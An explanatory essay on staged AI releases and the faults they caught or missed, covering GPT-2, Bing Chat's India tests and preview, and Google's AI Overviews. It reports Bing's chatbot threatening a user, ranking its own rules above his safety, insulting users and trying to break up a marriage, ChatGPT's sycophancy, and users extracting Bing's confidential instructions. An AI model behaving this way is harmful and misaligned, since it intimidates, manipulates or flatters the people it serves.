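# Limited previews and gradual rollouts that exposed defects in AI models

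## What a staged release is and how it can catch a fault

A staged release makes an AI model available to successively larger groups of people, with a chance to stop before each expansion. A company might give a new chatbot to its own staff, then to a few invited testers, then to a small share of its customers, and only then to everyone. Software companies worked this way well before current chatbots existed. The basic reason, according to Google's *Canarying Releases*, a handbook chapter for engineers, is that a test environment never quite matches the real one, tests rarely cover every case, and releasing to everyone at once exposes everyone to any defects.

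A defect in an AI model may be a behavioral fault, which is a way of responding or acting that the developer did not intend and that people encounter in ordinary use. For example, a chatbot might praise a dangerous plan, present made-up information as fact or insult the user. Misuse is when someone uses a working model for a bad purpose, such as writing a phishing email. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes a similar distinction between people who apply AI in ways that violate laws or democratic values and AI behavior that departs from human values, instructions or intent. The two can be hard to separate, as when a user goads a chatbot into a hostile reply. But the distinction matters for a staged release because ordinary users who run into a fault have good reason to complain, while people who misuse a model have reason to keep quiet.

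### The usual stages

Companies divide the release process differently, and many skip steps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has three broad headings: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A finer division has six stages, which differ in who uses the model, what the developer can see and how easily the developer can stop the rollout.

**Staff use** comes first. The developer can examine whole sessions, question the employees who ran them, and cut off access without affecting customers. In 2026 OpenAI gave some employees a model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that their use revealed failures the company's standard tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring from those failures, and then restored limited access. The drawback is that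 employees are few and do not use a chatbot the way the public does.

**Outside testers** are invited researchers and specialists, often instructed to make the model misbehave, which is called red teaming. The developer sees their reports and usually their sessions, and can still postpone the launch with little disruption. But it may not hear everything. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report on large general-purpose models, raised the concern that testers who share unflattering outputs could lose their early access. The report proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the testers, which would also bring in a wider range of uses.

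In a **limited preview**, members of the public join by invitation, from a waitlist or by opting in. The developer can now learn from their usage records, complaints and online posts. It can stop admitting people, tighten the limits on use or close the preview, though the public is likely to notice if it does. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the language model GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT, trained to follow instructions, both began as private betas. The company dropped the waitlist for its programming interface once it was more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. People who sign up for a preview tend to be enthusiasts, so their questions may not resemble those of other users.

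An **A/B test** removes that bias. The developer gives a random group of users the new version and compares their behavior and ratings with those of users on the old one. Stopping is easy because the old version is still running and the test group can go back to it. However, the test gives the developer less detail. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic (prone to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' interests), lists what the company watches in such a test: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. These are all aggregates, which a developer can study without reading a conversation.

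A **percentage rollout** moves a growing share of users or requests to the new version. Engineers call the first small share a canary, after the birds miners used to detect gas. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, reported that a new feature at LinkedIn took four steps on average to reach everyone, at about six days a step. They saw the early steps as a way to limit damage and poorly suited to measurement. If a share q of users has the new version, the variance of the measured difference between versions is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)). This is about 21 at a 5% share and 4 at a 50% share, so the variance is roughly five times as high at the smaller share.

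The developer can reverse a percentage rollout by sending traffic back to the old version, and software can do this automatically when errors rise. Some evidence suggests that staged releases work for ordinary software. Théo Chamley, a solutions architect at Google Cloud, reports that the navigation service Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. However, Waze was assessing its own practice, and app crashes are much easier to count than flattering replies from a chatbot.

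**General release** is the point at which all intended users have the model. The developer and journalists then see the full variety of use. If the developer hosts the model, it can update or withdraw every copy with little disruption, according to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024). It can also carry out a rollback, replacing the faulty version with the previous one. None of this is possible once outsiders have downloaded the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A leak can also end a stage early. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the case of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights leaked 12 days after the company Stability AI first offered it, only as a hosted service.

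### Three conditions for preventing harm

A stage can prevent harm only if the fault occurs among that stage's users, someone notices it, and someone able to stop the release acts. Google's engineers say a canary release needs nearly the same things: a way to apply the change to part of the service, a way to judge whether the change is good or bad, and a link from that judgment to the release process.

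Whether a fault occurs at all is partly a matter of numbers. Suppose that it appears in a fraction p of conversations and that the conversations are independent. Each one passes without the fault with probability 1 − p, and all n of them do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one appearance is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

A fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations has about a 9.5% chance of appearing in a preview of 1,000 conversations. In a preview of 100,000, the chance is above 99.99%, and the developer should expect about ten cases. A service that handles a million conversations a day would produce about a hundred cases daily. If a preview of 1,000 conversations produces no cases, the developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in 1,000, which is thirty times the rate in this example.

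In real use, the probability of a failure varies between conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives each query its own probability p of drawing out the bad behavior, so the chance of at least one failure is one minus the product of all the (1 − p) terms. A few queries with unusually high probabilities often account for much of the risk. The team, most of them at Anthropic, estimated these probabilities for a small test set, fitted a line to the ten highest (after a change of scale) and extended it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous requests were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Such forecasts are rough, but they give a developer an estimate of the risk that a clean test result alone does not provide.

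Both the method and the simple formula need test queries that resemble the later ones. If nobody in a preview asks for advice about a delusion, a fault in how the model handles delusions has a rate of zero there, and doubling the size of the preview does not help reveal it. Conversations are also not fully independent, so fifty sessions from one programmer cover less variety than one session each from fifty strangers. Developers can get some of this variety before release through deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model answers real past conversations.

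A fault can occur during a staged release and still go unnoticed. Google's chapter gives the example of a new version that fails on 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic. The overall error rate rises to only 1%, which barely shows on a graph until the engineers plot the two versions separately. Even so, this fault is easier to detect than a sycophantic answer, because a failed web request produces an error code. A sycophantic answer doesn't, and the user who receives it may well press thumbs-up.

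The last condition is that someone with authority over the launch acts on the warning. The people who notice a problem often don't make that decision, and vague unease is unlikely to persuade those who do when the figures are good. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off before the sycophantic ChatGPT update, but the company launched it anyway.

### Exposure, detection lag and repair lag

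Three quantities describe how widely a fault spread and how long it lasted. Exposure is how many people used the faulty version, and for how long. Detection lag is the time from the first use of that version until the developer recognizes the fault. Repair lag is the time from then until users no longer encounter the fault.

The same ChatGPT update illustrates these measures. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. The detection lag was about three days from the start of the rollout, and the repair lag was about two more, though the new prompt reduced the problem somewhat before the rollback was complete.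 The true detection lag was longer because users in the earlier A/B test already had the update, but OpenAI's account does not date that test. It also does not say how many people used the faulty version, so the total exposure cannot be calculated.

Keeping a stage small reduces total exposure only if it doesn't delay detection too much. Xu and colleagues give the example of a change that cuts revenue by 1%. Two weeks are not enough to detect the loss with 10% of users, but two days are enough with 50%. The smaller stage therefore results in more exposure, since a tenth of users for fourteen days equals 1.4 days of full exposure, compared with 1.0 for half of users over two days. A small first step is still the sensible choice when a fault could seriously harm a single person. But if that step runs for weeks without anyone being able to see the fault, it protects only the users outside it.

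### GPT-2 and the origin of iterative deployment

Concern about misuse motivated the best-known early staged release of a language model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size). It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI at first simply withheld the full model and began to call this a "staged release" only in May. Some researchers thought the decision prudent, and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

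OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases allowed time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. Four research partners helped. Cornell studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, and a center on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon examined the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect its text after the model was trained further. In August, OpenAI wrote that partners' findings or malicious use of the version it had just published could still change its plan to release the largest one.

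In November, OpenAI reported that people rated the credibility of the full GPT-2 model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the previous version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. It cited the small increase over the previous version as a reason to release the full model. Middlebury researchers had shown that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company had said in August that a working system would probably need to catch at least 99.9%. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

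GPT-2's release is a weak test of whether staging catches faults. Each step made the model larger but didn't change the audience, since anyone could download every version, and OpenAI could not take a version back once it was out. OpenAI could only withhold the larger versions it had not yet released, and by August it had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

From June 2020 OpenAI hosted its newer models itself and offered them through a programming interface it controlled, at first to a small group. By March 2022 it was describing its approach as "continuous iteration". OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malware, but the hundreds of actors it caught misusing GPT-3 had a much wider range of aims, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of outputs to counter disinformation,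 but found that the cap had little effect on violations of its rules.

OpenAI now calls the policy "iterative deployment". In its statement of principles, OpenAI argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, will arrive through a series of gradually more useful systems, so the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the use of the current one. In the same statement, it describes GPT-2 as a product of the opposite outlook, in which one sudden leap was coming and extreme caution made sense. Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release, rejected this account, saying that the launch was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it (Fortune, 2025). The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage, since they show that OpenAI released the model in steps, published what it learned at each one, and made the last step depend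 on the results.

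## Bing Chat's waitlist preview, 2022–2023

Bing Chat is probably the best-known case of a limited preview exposing a behavioral fault. Microsoft added the chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, using a model from its partner OpenAI, and let people in from a waitlist. Within about a week, users were posting conversations in which it insulted them, threatened them or insisted that the year was still 2022. Microsoft limited the length of conversations ten days after the launch. However, a user in India had complained of much the same behavior eleven weeks before the launch, during a test that Microsoft had not publicized.

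### The tests in India

Microsoft had been testing a chat feature under the code name Sydney for years. A spokesperson said the tests began in India in late 2020 and used "earlier models", according to Fortune (2023). Digital Trends relayed a claim that Microsoft tested the chatbot in India and Indonesia sometime between November 2022 and January 2023.

On November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot was misbehaving. According to HotHardware's *Microsoft Sydney AI Chatbot Offers Alarming, Dark Reply*, it turned rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sophia, and it called Gupta's threat to report it "a useless action". Bloomberg's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) quotes other replies from the complaint, including "You are either desperate or delusional"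 and "I am perfect and superior". The programmer Simon Willison linked to the thread the following February in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (2023) and found in it all the misbehavior that preview users had just been reporting.

Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though it noted that they resembled the later ones. The date of the post, November 2022, is better evidence, because the chatbot's manner became famous only in February 2023 and a hoaxer would have had no example to copy.

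*Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that the customer service representative who answered the complaint seemed not to know what the chatbot was and asked whether the post was about "a Bing issue". Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. In February, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback" about such behavior. He later conceded that the team's analysis had overlooked some complaints.

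Bloomberg, by contrast, reported that Microsoft had spent months tuning its models to fix such responses. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. The company statement Bloomberg quotes mentions only general "insights" from the earlier tests, so it is weak evidence that anyone had worked on this particular problem.

### The safety board and OpenAI's warning

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft wrote in October 2023 that the companies had established the process in 2021 and had used it for several models, including GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. According to Roose (2024) in the New York Times, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained the unreleased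 GPT-4.

Microsoft at first denied that the India tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, its spokesman Frank Shaw reversed the denial. He said Bing had run "a small flight", a software term for a test on some users. The test mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. Shaw added that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later.

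Later testimony supports this. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI, told a federal court in 2026 that GPT-4 had run in Bing in India before the board evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Campbell did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she thought the company needed to establish reliable safety processes before the technology became more powerful. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also failed to tell the company's own board of directors about the test, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. TechCrunch describes the episode as one of the red flags that led the directors to briefly fire Altman in 2023.

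Kokotajlo also said the safety board learned of the tests from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling Bing out more broadly. Shaw's quoted statement confirms the test and the missing review but does not address this claim.

It is also unclear which model insulted Gupta. Microsoft attributed Sydney to earlier models, but the flight sent GPT-4 results to an unknown share of users. If an earlier model wrote the replies, the fault persisted after Microsoft changed models. If the early GPT-4 did, Microsoft had a direct warning about the model it was about to launch.

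According to unnamed people familiar with the matter, OpenAI also cautioned Microsoft in early 2023 against putting GPT-4 into Bing without further training, and Microsoft went ahead anyway. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* summarizes the Wall Street Journal story that relied on these sources.

### What the preview's users encountered

Microsoft announced the new Bing on February 7, 2023. A little over a week later, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first seven days, reported testers in more than 169 countries. They had given 71% of the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up. (Bloomberg gave the figure as 77%.)

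Some errors were visible in the launch demonstration itself. According to *Bing* (Willison, 2023), Dmitri Brereton checked the examples and found that the chatbot had made up many of the figures in a comparison of two clothing companies, Gap and Lululemon. It put Lululemon's diluted earnings per share at $1.65 instead of the correct $2.00. Microsoft acknowledged in its post that answers to such questions needed to improve, and it planned to give the model four times as much source material when users asked for numbers from financial reports.

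The conversations that drew most attention were hostile or emotional. Willison reproduces several:

- A Reddit user asked where the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. The chatbot replied that the film would not come out until December 2022. The user then asked for the date, and it correctly answered February 12, 2023. When the user pressed the point, it insisted that the year was 2022 and suggested that the user's phone might have a virus. It later wrote "You have not been a good user" and asked for an apology.
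- Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich who had published the chatbot's confidential instructions, asked whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. It replied that its rules were more important and threatened to report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again.
- Another user pointed out that the chatbot could not remember previous sessions. It produced long runs of nearly identical sentences about feeling sad and scared.

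The declaration of love came in a conversation with Roose, the journalist who later reported on the India tests. In a column carried by Business Standard, he wrote that the session "ended with the chatbot trying to break up my marriage". For *Users say Microsoft's Bing chatbot gets defensive and testy* (2023), AFP asked the chatbot about a news report that the chatbot had accused Microsoft of spying on employees. It called the report a "smear campaign against me and Microsoft". Reddit users also described getting advice from it on hacking a Facebook account, which is closer to misuse than to a behavioral fault.

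Most of this evidence is screenshots that users posted. Willison considered whether the Avatar exchange was a prank and decided it was probably real, because it matched other examples and the user's posting history looked genuine. Microsoft then confirmed the general pattern in its post, but not the individual conversations.

The 71% approval rate revealed little of this. If one rated answer in 1,000 were hostile and everyone who received one pressed thumbs-down, the rate would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Users' posts exposed what the average could not, since people who received threats from Bing were keen to share them. Favorable ratings also hid a fault in OpenAI's GPT-4o two years later.

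### Why the conversations went wrong

Microsoft wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or "be prompted/provoked" into unhelpful replies or an unintended tone. It suggested that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages.

Both causes are plausible given how such chatbots work. Each time the user sends a message, the model receives its standing instructions, the conversation so far and any search results, and writes a continuation. In a long session, the newest question is a small part of that text, and a conversation that has already become strange makes a strange continuation more likely. But Microsoft said only that it believed these were the causes, and published no measurements to support this.

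The conversations only partly fit Microsoft's account. In the Avatar dispute, the chatbot told the user "You are wasting my time and yours" in reply to the eighth message that Willison quotes or describes. Willison gives only highlights, so the true count may be higher, but the exchange had turned unpleasant a few messages earlier. The chatbot's reply to von Hagen answered a single question. A long session may have made the fault more likely or more severe, but hostility could apparently begin well before the fifteenth question.

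Copying the user's tone also doesn't explain the Avatar exchange well. The user disagreed repeatedly but stayed fairly polite, and at one point offered to explain the mistake, yet the chatbot became more hostile. A better explanation may be that the model was continuing a quarrel that its own earlier replies had helped create. Willison similarly sees the "sad and scared" conversation as a language model predicting the next words after training on too much bad science fiction. This would explain the escalation, but it is a general account of language models rather than a finding about Bing.

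Several people, using different methods, extracted essentially the same document containing the chatbot's instructions, so it was probably genuine. It told Sydney to refuse requests to reveal or change its rules because they were "confidential and permanent". The hostile reply to von Hagen used that exact phrase and repeated the document's list of ways to handle harmful requests. The instructions clearly supplied some of the reply's wording, but they did not tell the chatbot to value its rules above a person's safety or to threaten anyone.

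Web search contributed in some cases. Before answering von Hagen, the chatbot searched for his name, and its reply mentioned his recent tweets about its instructions. It then called him "a potential threat to my integrity and safety". A chatbot without search would not have had access to those tweets. But search cannot explain the conversation about memory, which needed no outside information.

According to the leaked instructions, the model's internal knowledge stopped at some point in 2021, so a film due in December 2022 was still unreleased when its training data ended. This explains why the model first got the date wrong, but not why it refused to accept a correction.

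Willison's main theory was that Microsoft had relied on written instructions and skipped reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people choose the better of several answers, and training makes answers like those more likely. OpenAI had used it to train ChatGPT, which had been public since the end of November without producing anything like Bing's range of strange replies. OpenAI's reported warning about the lack of further training supports Willison's theory. However, a detailed instruction document does not show that Microsoft skipped the training, and another journalistic account describes workers choosing between pairs of answers from Microsoft's version of the model. It seems more likely that the training was inadequate than that Microsoft did none at all.

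These explanations can all be true. A model with too little training for long or adversarial conversations would be more likely to keep arguing, and the instructions and search results would give it things to argue about. The training explanation has additional support because OpenAI reportedly raised the problem before the preview began.

### Turn limits as a repair

On February 17, Microsoft limited Bing Chat to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is a user's message and the chatbot's reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge*, a post published the next week, explained that long sessions had confused the underlying model in "a handful of cases". Users had already asked for longer chats. Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, which it said would cover natural daily use for the vast majority of people, and said it would soon raise the daily limit to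 100. On March 8, it raised the limits again, to 10 per session and 120 per day.

A cap on turns prevents long conversations, in which the fault is most likely to appear. Let h_t be the probability that the fault appears at turn t, given that it has not appeared earlier in the session. As with separate conversations, the chance of at least one appearance is one minus the product of the (1 − h_t) terms. A cap of five turns removes every term after the fifth. It does not change the model, so h_1 to h_5 stay the same.

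Suppose that h_t is 1 in 10,000 for the first 14 turns and 1 in 100 after that. These numbers are invented, since Microsoft published none. A session of 30 turns then has about a 15% chance of producing the fault. If the user has to split those 30 turns into six sessions of five, the chance falls about fiftyfold, to 0.3%, because each new session starts with an empty conversation and the count returns to turn one.

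A company can apply a cap like this in days, so it is a sensible first response, but it is a poor substitute for correcting the model. The cap does not make a hostile answer to a first question, like the one von Hagen apparently received, any less likely. It also stopped people from having long conversations for harmless reasons. When Microsoft raised the limit from five turns to ten, users were again exposed to whatever risk remained at turns six to ten. Microsoft wrote that it was continuing to improve the model, so that risk may have fallen by March, but the higher limit is not evidence that it had.

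The five-turn cap also prevented very long sessions, one of the unusual uses that Microsoft had said the preview existed to find. The company therefore got no new examples of them just when it needed some to test a correction. Raising the limit in small steps was a reasonable way to get some of that information back, because Microsoft could watch each step and lower the limit again if complaints returned.

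The company also said it would test a setting that let users choose a more precise, balanced or creative tone. Choosing a precise tone, however, does not keep a model from losing track of a long conversation.

### Microsoft's defense of testing in the open

Microsoft argued that it could have found the problem only by releasing the chatbot. In its first-week post, it said that building such a product "can't be done solely in the lab". In the follow-up post, it said that long and intricate sessions were "not something we would typically find with internal testing" and that finding them was the reason for the preview. Yusuf Mehdi, the vice president for consumer marketing, told Axios, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab". NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes Mehdi as an example of companies rejecting the more cautious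 approach of keeping a product in the lab until it is fully tested and safe.

Microsoft's argument has some merit. The company was surprised that people used the chatbot for entertainment and to explore the world in general, and it mentioned a few sessions that lasted two hours. Employees checking whether a search tool gives good answers might never talk to it for that long. Microsoft had also done serious internal work. According to Matsakis, the company's president, Brad Smith, said that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied potential harms and built special measurement systems before the launch.

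The 2022 complaint is compatible with the claim about internal testing, because Gupta was a member of the public, and it may even support the general view that outsiders find faults that employees miss. But it seriously weakens the case for the February preview as the way to find this fault, because a test with outside users had already produced a written example on Microsoft's own forum. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports that there were already documented complaints about the chatbot's behavior after long conversations. Microsoft could have learned of the problem by reading its forum, then asked a few employees to hold long arguments with the chatbot before anyone joined from the waitlist.

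Such tests would not have required much imagination. Gupta compared the chatbot to another machine, and the Avatar user corrected it about the year. An ordinary person might do either in the first hour. Matsakis forgives executives for missing a few forum posts but argues they should have known that chatbots tend to go wrong when users provoke them. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn an earlier chatbot from Twitter in less than 24 hours, after it began posting racist and sexist messages.

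It is harder to say how much internal testing would have been enough. The hostile sessions may have been rare, and more short test conversations would not have revealed a fault that mostly appears in long ones. A few long sessions, with testers told to disagree and complain, would have been a much better use of the same time.

### Exposure, lags and the conditions that failed

Total exposure is unknown for both stages. Microsoft called the India flight small, and Windows Central described the February preview group as "small but growing". Microsoft did not give the number of testers or of sessions that turned hostile in either of its two posts. The unrestricted preview lasted ten days, but many users had it for less time. Willison noted on February 15 that people on the waitlist had begun to get access that week.

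For the preview alone, both lags were short. Microsoft publicly acknowledged the fault about eight days after the launch and imposed the cap about two days later. The detection lag was therefore at most about eight days, and the repair lag was at least about two days if the cap counts as the repair. If only a corrected model counts, the repair lag was longer and its end date is unknown.

Counting from Gupta's complaint on November 23 instead gives 86 days to February 17, and the fault may have begun earlier. The split between detection lag and repair lag depends on who had to recognize the problem. According to Parakhin, his team did not know about it until February, so nearly all of that time would be detection lag. According to Kokotajlo, the joint safety board had heard about strange behavior before the wider rollout, so at least part of it would be repair lag. The two accounts could both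 be true if the board's information never reached the people running Bing.

The India tests met the first of the three conditions for a stage to prevent harm, since the fault occurred and users noticed it and complained. The second condition failed inside Microsoft, because the complaint did not reach Parakhin's team in a form that it recognized. If Kokotajlo is right, the third failed as well, since a board meant to review risky releases knew that something was wrong and let the rollout continue. The board was also poorly placed to act, because Microsoft had started the test without asking it.

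The February preview met all three conditions, though imperfectly. The fault appeared quickly because people outside Microsoft were using the chatbot for things its designers had not planned. Reddit users and journalists then made it impossible to overlook. Microsoft had the authority and the technical means to cap every session at once, and it did so without closing the preview or returning users to the old search page. The cap protected later users from most long quarrels, but people who joined in the first ten days had already served as testers for a fault that Microsoft could have learned about in November.

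## Opt-in trials and beta labels: Google's AI Overviews and Apple's news summaries

Unlike the people who joined a waitlist for Bing Chat's preview, people who use a search engine or check their phone usually haven't knowingly chosen to try something new. Google tested AI-written search answers on volunteers for a year before it began showing them to everyone in the United States in May 2024. Within about ten days, users were sharing answers that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks every day. Apple tested AI summaries of phone notifications for about three months and released them in October 2024. It suspended them for news apps in January 2025, after they had attributed false headlines to publishers. Testers had publicly reported false output from both features well before release.

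### From volunteers to everyone

Making a feature the default can change how often it fails, even if the software stays the same. Enthusiasts who sign up for an experiment expect mistakes. Once the feature is on for everyone, questions also come from children, people in a hurry and people with urgent medical worries. Many of them will assume that whatever appears at the top of the page is reliable. *Google's new AI-powered search results include links to malware and scam websites*, published by Tom's Guide, raised this concern when Google began showing AI answers to people who had not opted in and might not know about the risk of misinformation.

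The effect is easier to see if we sort questions into types. Let w_k be the share of questions of type k, r_k the chance that an answer to one of them is false, and b_k the chance that the reader believes a false answer. Out of N answers, the expected number that mislead someone is

N × Σ w_k r_k b_k

A trial can estimate r_k only for the types of question its volunteers ask. Making the feature the default then changes N, w_k and b_k simultaneously, so a small number of complaints during the trial is weak evidence about what will happen afterward.

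The move from an experiment to a nationwide release also gives more people a reason to look for failures, because mistakes that would have been treated as bug reports can now be shared as jokes. In *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search*, Willison mentions hearing that AI companies talk internally about "screenshot attacks", bugs whose biggest risk is an embarrassing screenshot. *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry* (Sarkar, 2025) examines the social function that such answers have for the people who discuss them.

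People who hunt for failures raise the share of strange questions, but b_k is close to zero for them, because someone who asks how many rocks to eat as a test is unlikely to follow the answer. Popular screenshots therefore help to find faults but are a poor measure of the harm those faults do. A plausible mistake about a medicine could mislead far more people, even if nobody found it funny enough to post.

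### Google's year of trials

In May 2023, Google's *Supercharging Search with generative AI* announced the Search Generative Experience, an experiment that placed a written answer above the usual links. Only people in the United States who signed up through Search Labs, Google's program for early experiments, could use it. Google acknowledged the technology's limitations and restricted the types of search that would produce an AI answer. *3 new ways generative AI can help you search* (Esmaeilzadeh and Venkatachary, 2023) reported that Google began letting people in from the waitlist on May 25.

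By August, one volunteer, search-ranking consultant Lily Ray, had found dangerous answers by trying searches that seemed likely to cause trouble. Gizmodo's *‘Benefits of Slavery’* reports that one user who asked how to cook *Amanita ocreata*, a deadly mushroom, got step-by-step instructions that included using enough water to leach out the toxins, which do not dissolve in water. The system had apparently confused the mushroom with *Amanita muscaria*, a less dangerous species. Other answers listed the benefits of slavery and gave the price of a Toblerone bar at Walmart as $129.87 instead of $2.38.

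Google told Gizmodo that it was working on these specific problems and that the experiment was "limited to people who have opted in". Each answer began with a disclaimer that the technology was experimental. Gizmodo reproduced Ray's results, but Google stopped showing AI answers for some of the searches immediately after the reporters asked for comment. Ray agreed that the trial existed to find such blind spots but thought Google should have looked for them in private.

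In March 2024 Google began testing its AI answers on a small percentage of US search traffic, including people who had never signed up. Schwartz reports in *Google starts testing AI overviews from SGE in main Google search interface* that Google wanted feedback from a more general population. This was a sensible correction for the bias of a volunteer trial. However, Google started with questions it was highly confident it could answer, such as how to get marks off painted walls, so the test left out many of the odd questions people might ask. The same month, Ray reported that the AI answers were recommending spam sites.

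Google began the general US release on May 14, under the name AI Overviews. Reid (2024) wrote in *Generative AI in Search* that people had already used the feature billions of times through Search Labs. Hundreds of millions of users would have it that week, and Google expected to reach more than a billion by the end of the year. Users could not opt out, according to The A.V. Club's *Google’s AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion*. Reid also described the Gemini model behind the launch as new. Google may therefore have changed the model as well as the audience, which would make the trial's results less informative about the release.

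### Where the glue and the rocks came from

AI Overviews probably relied on retrieval-augmented generation, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Google's AI Overviews gets things wrong*. The system searches for web pages relevant to the question and passes text from them to a language model, which uses it to write an answer. This makes the model less likely to invent facts, but the search can select a page that is relevant but not serious, and the model can then repeat a joke as advice. The answer also leaves out most of the context that would help a reader recognize the joke.

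The glue answer appeared when someone searched for how to keep cheese from sliding off pizza. A screenshot reproduced on downes.ca, dated May 22, shows a suggestion to add "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce". The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* traced it to an 11-year-old comment in a Reddit thread about the same problem. The commenter praised the "unique flavor" of glue and named a favorite brand. A reader of the thread would see that this was a joke, but Google's answer suggested glue in the same matter-of-fact tone as the tip before it, which was to mix the cheese into the sauce.

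The rock answer began with a 2021 article in the satirical newspaper The Onion, in which geologists recommended eating at least one small rock a day. ResFrac, which makes geological software, reposted the article because its photograph showed a geophysicist who advised the company, according to an update to ResFrac's *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021). This put the joke on the website of a real company in the field. Almost no serious page discusses how many rocks people should eat, so a search on the question would return little else.

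Gruber (2024) recorded the result, in which Google credited the advice to geologists at UC Berkeley, mentioned the digestive benefits of minerals, and warned that pebbles could get stuck in the large intestine. The A.V. Club found that Google had also repeated a 2005 Onion joke about the color of the CIA's highlighters, so ResFrac's repost was not the only route for such jokes.

In June, The Verge reported that Google's AI Overview still gave the wrong answer to a search about how much glue to put on pizza, and now cited a Business Insider article about the original mistake. *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) compared this to the old prank of linking web pages to misleading phrases until Google ranked them highly. When Fortune's reporters tried similar searches, no overview appeared.

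A system that learns to avoid satire could still rely on other kinds of bad sources. ProPublica later investigated a company that seemed not to exist as described and traced its website to a cheap AI website builder, whose homepage promised customers that they would "appear on Google and AI search automatically".

### Google's explanation and its repairs

In *AI Overviews*, published on May 30, Google wrote that before the launch it had red-teamed the feature, tested it on samples of typical searches and run it on a share of real traffic. But it said there was "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature", many of them with new searches. According to Google, practically no one had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and some of the new searches seemed designed to produce errors. It also warned that many screenshots were fake, including some about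 leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant. Fake screenshots are a drawback of relying on the public to find faults, because other readers cannot easily tell which examples are genuine.

Google's explanation for the missed faults is only partly convincing. Google reported content policy violations, meaning potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise forbidden answers, on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. A fault that occurred once in every 7 million uses would appear about 140 times in a billion. The trial had several billion uses, so it was probably large enough to contain even very rare faults of the kinds its users could trigger. The more serious gaps were in the range of questions users asked and in Google's ability to notice bad answers.

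Some of those gaps were easy to anticipate. A test of typical searches leaves out strange ones, and the March test favored questions Google expected to answer well. A red team could have turned a list of Onion headlines into searches in an afternoon. The Reddit comment had been public for more than a decade, and cheese sliding off pizza is an ordinary problem.

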